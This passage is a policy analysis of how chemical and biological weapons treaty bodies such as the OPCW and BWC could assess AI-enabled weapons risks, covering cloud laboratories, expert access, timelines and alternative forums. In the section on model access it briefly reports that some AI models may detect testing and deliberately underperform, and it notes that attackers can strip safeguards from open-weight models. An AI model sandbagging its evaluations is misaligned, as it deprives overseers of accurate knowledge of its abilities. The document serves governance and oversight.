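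Licensing works better for laboratories than for software. There are few cloud laboratories, and officials can find them and inspect their equipment, whereas a model on the internet may have thousands of copies. *US Commerce hears export control pitch on cloud labs amid AI-biotech fears* (Dress, 2025) reported that in June 2025 a researcher urged a US Commerce Department committee to consider export controls on cloud laboratories and robotics. The researcher argued partly that controls would help the United States stay ahead in AI and biotechnology. Mixing security with competition would make export controls harder to justify to countries that already suspect them of being trade barriers.

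Officials also need to explain the rules to the companies that must follow them. Brockmann and colleagues recommend direct contact with cloud laboratories, and cite a Canadian government review of biosecurity that found raising awareness was the more cost-effective way to get people to comply. Contact also has a legal benefit, because a company that officials have briefed can't easily claim it didn't know the rules. The Australia Group could help by publishing guidance on company compliance programmes, which it had not done by May 2025.

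In his chapter of a 2025 collection from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, Marc-Michael Blum recommends preparing new rules but not bringing them into force until the risks and benefits are clearer. He would watch small and medium-sized companies especially closely, because they may be more exposed to hostile customers than large ones. In 2022, he had doubted that AI would help attackers much. Waiting to enforce new rules makes sense for design software, where a bad rule could obstruct medical research. It is less convincing for cloud laboratories, because checking customers and keeping records would be useful even if AI added little to the danger.

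Amending the CWC is the least practical option. At least a third of the 193 members, or 65, would have to support holding an amendment conference. There, a majority of all members would have to vote in favour with none voting against, and every government that voted in favour would then have to ratify the change. The drafters would also need a definition of forbidden software that did not cover ordinary chemistry tools and would still make sense ten years later.

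## Are treaty meetings a suitable place to assess AI threats?

Treaty meetings are a poor place to find out what an AI model can do, because delegates meet too rarely and can't examine the most capable models before release. They are a much better place to decide what a new ability means for the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and almost the only place where governments can discuss each other's weapons programmes. It would make more sense for specialists to test the models and pass the results to the treaty bodies, but there appears to be no regular channel for passing them on.

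Whether treaty meetings are a suitable place to assess AI threats depends on who attends, how fast they work, whether they can examine AI models, whether they can act on what they learn, and how many states take part.

### Who is in the room

The OPCW does fairly well on expertise. Its AI group included chemists, AI specialists and company staff, and its Scientific Advisory Board is permanent. At a dialogue UNIDIR helped run in August 2026, participants looked at the board as one model for the BWC. The board's members serve rotating terms, and an informal balance of regions and genders helps it stay independent and legitimate.

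The BWC has no such board yet, so the expertise at its meetings depends on whom governments send. In August 2026, 33 experts from developing countries attended the session with funding from five governments and the EU. But the chair split the talks into small groups that met at the same time, and some smaller delegations told CBW Events privately that they couldn't follow them all. Several had only one person available most of the time, and that person might have to cover export controls, verification and virology in one afternoon.

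Few people who build AI models attend treaty meetings. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the private sector produced 91 per cent of notable new models in 2025. US institutions produced 59 of the notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Most delegations therefore come from countries with no leading developer to consult.

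### Twenty months against seven weeks

The OPCW's Director-General announced the AI group in July 2024. The group started work almost six months later, in January 2025, finished its mandate in December and published its report in March 2026, about 20 months after the announcement.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each language model. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for nearly as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026), the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Twenty months is long enough for 12 leads of that length.

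The AI group merged its drafts using Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only in late September 2025, when the group's year was three-quarters over. OpenAI released a new top scorer, GPT-5.4 Pro, the week the report came out, and a still higher-scoring model in April, before the Scientific Advisory Board was due to discuss the report in May.

An AI model that takes the lead on Epoch AI's score does not necessarily pose a new threat, because the score measures general ability rather than skill in chemistry or biology. The gap between successive leaders can also be smaller than the margin of error. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 and Claude Opus 4.6, a rival released a month earlier, scored 155.6, but the likely ranges for the two overlap by more than two-thirds. Over 20 months, though, a dozen small improvements can add up to a large one.

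This matters more for some types of conclusion than for others. An estimate of how much a chatbot helps a beginner applies to the chatbot that the researchers tested, and may be wrong a year later. A judgement that automated laboratories are still mostly found in advanced research may also be wrong by then.

Conclusions about the law stay valid much longer than conclusions about particular AI models. A poison made to kill people is a chemical weapon regardless of which program designed it. If a country has no law against developing such a weapon, new models won't change that.

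Signs of misuse also stay useful for a fairly long time, because they depend more on what people want than on what a model can do. A customer who hides their identity and asks for a highly toxic chemical without a good reason will still look suspicious in 2030. But one sign on the AI group's list, unusual patterns of queries, will need regular updating. An AI agent doing legitimate research might send thousands of queries overnight, which would look strange coming from a person.

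The AI group reached a similar conclusion about its own work in its March 2026 report for the OPCW, writing that no single time-limited assessment could remain sufficient. A sensible response would be to publish the long-lasting advice once and issue a few pages on new abilities every three or four months.

Assessors outside the treaty bodies are slow too. Researchers published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) in February, 13 months after the previous edition. One of its most striking results is that OpenAI's o3 model, which had by then been out for ten months, did better than 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

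### Access to the models

Neither treaty's bodies appear to have an agreement with a developer to test unreleased models. The United Nations panel found that even government experts mostly receive only the test data that developers choose to share, so confidence in a model's safety rests largely on the developers' goodwill. It also warned that some models may detect that they are being tested and perform below their ability, which makes a company's test scores less useful.

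Treaty bodies could do some testing without anyone's permission, because many developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. If the gap is similar in chemistry, the OPCW could test roughly what the leading closed models could do four months earlier. It would need powerful computers and more AI staff.

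Such tests would also be realistic, because an attacker can download the same models and remove their safeguards. But the four-month gap between closed and open-weight models makes the slow timetable more worrying. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability on the day the OPCW announced a new expert group, an open-weight model might have it before the group started work.

The treaties can make it harder to test AI for these threats. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study whether AI helps people make weapons may inadvertently break national security laws or the two treaties. They often test AI on harmless stand-in tasks instead, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria.

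Treaty members could reduce this problem themselves. The CWC already permits research for protection against toxic chemicals, so its Conference could explain which AI tests fall under that exception and what precautions they require. An AI institute could advise on the wording, but it couldn't give researchers in other countries the same assurance.

### Authority to act and reach across states

Both treaties' meetings have authority over governments, which must enforce the bans at home and can regulate companies. The meetings cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model.

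The main strength of treaty meetings is their reach, since nearly every state belongs to both treaties. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions on governing AI. Almost all of them must belong to at least one of the two treaties, so an OPCW or BWC meeting may be one of the few places where their officials can question specialists about AI and weapons.

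### How other bodies compare

| Body | Expertise | Speed | Access to models | Authority | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Chemists, inspectors, some AI specialists | 20 months for its AI report | No known access before release | Members can decide by vote | 193 states |
| BWC meetings | Diplomats and visiting experts | No regular assessment yet | No known access before release | Consensus in the Working Group | 189 states |
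| Government AI institutes | AI testers, with help from weapons specialists | Can test before a release | By agreement with developers | Advise their own governments | A small group of countries |
| International AI Safety Report | Researchers in many fields | About a year between editions | Mostly uses published results | None | No membership |
| UN scientific panel | 40 scientists | Yearly report, with briefs in between | Mostly uses published results | None | Created by the UN General Assembly |
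| Frontier Model Forum | AI companies | Depends on the project | Through its member companies | None over governments | Its member companies |
| 1925 Geneva Protocol | No expert body | No regular assessment | None | Bans use in war | Many states, but fewer than the BWC |

Government AI institutes, such as CAISI in the United States, are best placed to measure what a model can do, though rival governments may not trust their findings. Wilton Park's account of its 2025 workshop describes the institutes as "designed to compel companies to share information with government", but the UN panel's findings suggest that companies still decide most of what they share.

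The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, has the easiest access to the models and can pay for expensive research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a study the forum jointly funded on how much AI helps beginners in practice. This is probably the 153-person laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. However, the forum's member companies have a commercial interest in the results and a say in which questions get funded.

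The UN panel described the network of government institutes, the Frontier Model Forum and several similar venues as partial and ad hoc. It suggested a permanent UN platform for developers, governments and scientists as one promising addition.

### What the two international reports found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons in some detail. It concludes that general-purpose AI can give people detailed information relevant to making these weapons, but that nobody knows how much this increases the danger. Earlier trials found little or no benefit from AI. A newer trial found a substantial benefit on tasks that stand in for weapons work, but the report calls for larger studies to confirm such results.

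The report also gives reason to worry about specialised tools. One group of researchers judged that 23 per cent of the highest-performing AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards. Chemical risks have been tested less than biological ones, which is a particular problem for the OPCW.

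The United Nations panel says much less. It can't yet draw confident conclusions on several subjects, including the malicious use of chemical and biological technology by non-state groups. It says that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the size of the risk is poorly understood. It cites no study for that statement and reports no separate finding on chemicals.

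The two reports are not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, is the first author of one and co-chairs the panel behind the other, which cites that report several times. The two teams' shared uncertainty is still informative, because both looked for good evidence about real attacks and found little.

### State weapons programmes

Military misuse of chemistry and biology may be the most serious danger, but the UN panel treats it as outside its mandate because the General Assembly limited the panel's work to non-military matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no such limit, but it notes that information about how states use AI in this field is often classified.

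State weapons programmes are central to both treaties. A government that suspects another of using AI to design a nerve agent can raise the matter at the OPCW, under a ban both governments have already accepted. A technical institute could report that a model can help with such work, but would have no agreed procedure for questioning the suspected government.

This advantage is partly theoretical, because intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence and rarely want to reveal how they got it. But if the whole subject moved to AI bodies, governments would have nowhere suitable to raise a suspicion when they have evidence they can share.

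### The Geneva Protocol as an alternative

After the August 2026 BWC session, Richard Guthrie wrote in CBW Events that individual delegates were already wondering whether another forum might be more useful for controlling biological weapons. No delegation had formally proposed this. Guthrie thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice, because scientific advice could help investigate alleged attacks, and such investigations would fall within the Protocol's scope.

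The Protocol also has no equivalent of the BWC's Article X, the promise to share peaceful technology, so delegates would avoid one of the BWC's most stubborn disputes, which is how to balance a science body against a cooperation body. And it covers both chemical and biological weapons, which would suit AI tools that apply to both.

However, the Protocol applies too late to address AI's main risks. It bans the use of these weapons in war, while AI is most likely to help with design and planning, long before anyone uses a weapon. It also has no staff or regular meetings, so governments would have to create the institutions that the BWC lacks. Russia and Iran also belong to the Protocol, and they may be no easier to negotiate with there. The Protocol could be a useful fallback for investigating attacks, but not for tracking new AI models.

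### Objections to using treaty meetings

One objection to using BWC meetings to assess AI threats is that any single member can block the Working Group's report. Several members also still disagree about what the proposed science body may do. But governments need to agree only on a decision, not on every scientific judgement that informs it. Speakers at UNIDIR's August dialogue said that an expert report that records disagreement can be more useful than one that hides it. According to CBW Events, the draft that delegations revised in August would give members reports every year through the Review Group, the part of the science body that is open to all of them. But delegations have not settled what role consensus would play in the body's work, so its advice might face a veto too. The veto is less of a problem at the OPCW because its members can vote.

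The shortage of developers is easier to fix. The OPCW's AI group managed to involve several large companies, but small ones are harder to reach. Participants at the Wilton Park workshop thought that start-ups were often unaware of how people might misuse their products and had little time or money for meetings with officials. They suggested finding these companies through chambers of commerce, start-up programmes and investors' networks. That would probably work better than inviting very small companies to week-long meetings in Geneva.

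Accusations between states are a more serious obstacle. In August, Russia wanted the section on the BWC's annual reports to take account of its proposal on military laboratories abroad. A delegation could similarly use a finding about an American or Chinese AI model to attack the country that made it. Experts can reduce this risk by assessing tools instead of governments and by publishing their methods. They can't remove it, because states will always raise some unfair suspicions in a forum where they can question each other's weapons programmes. Rivals can still reach agreements there. On the last day of the August session, the United States and Iran both asked for more time to consider the section on annual reports, and delegations agreed on it the same afternoon.

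Exaggerated claims about AI may also encourage people to seek these weapons. If a minister announces that anyone can now make a nerve agent with a chatbot, people who had never considered it may decide to try. Speakers could avoid much of this risk by stating which model they mean, who used it, for what task and compared with what. The alarming claim that "AI has put nerve agents within everyone's reach" gives officials almost no useful information. A government could act on a more specific statement, such as "Trained chemists planned a harmless test molecule 30 per cent faster with this tool" (the figure is invented). Nobody can force a minister to speak this carefully, but a standing group of experts could correct the record afterwards.

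### Links between developers, institutes and treaty bodies

The most frequently tried way to get scientific advice to diplomats is to hold briefings for delegates, as UNIDIR and the BWC's support unit do. According to UNIDIR, members of the UN Secretary-General's scientific board have learned that advice has an effect only after someone puts it in terms diplomats understand. Each briefing therefore needs a short paper in plain language and at least one delegation willing to raise the briefing's main point in the official session.

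The OPCW's AI group proposed partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals. Developers would learn what the treaty bans, and the OPCW would hear about new tools sooner. To be useful, a partnership with a developer would need a named contact on each side and a rule about what the developer must report and when. It would also need confidentiality terms, because a developer won't discuss an unreleased model if its competitors might hear about it.

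Participants at Wilton Park recommended lending staff between organisations, which had worked well when health and police specialists first joined efforts against biological and chemical weapons. An AI institute could send a tester for a year to the OPCW or to the BWC's support unit, which has a staff of four. Somebody would have to pay the salary. The tester's government would also have to let them share what they know with colleagues from countries it distrusts, which is probably harder.

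The same workshop proposed that the G7-led Global Partnership write open letters to treaty bodies with questions about new technology. The letters would take little effort to write, but each treaty body would need someone who can answer them. The OPCW could pass a letter to its Scientific Advisory Board, while the BWC will have no equivalent until its members create one.

Governments could also describe a problem and invite companies to solve it, as NATO does in a programme that workshop participants admired. For example, the OPCW might ask for software that helps a cloud laboratory recognise a suspicious order without seeing the customer's trade secrets. The OPCW would need prize money, harmless sample orders for testing, and a laboratory willing to try the winning entry.

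Treaty bodies could benefit most from a regular summary of test results from several AI institutes. The institutes would have to agree on a few common tests and report all results in the same format, including those that showed no danger. For the OPCW, a four-page summary three times a year would be far more current than another 20-month report. Its experts could then concentrate on what the results mean for inspections and the law. The institutes' governments would first have to accept that Russia, China and Iran would also read the summary.
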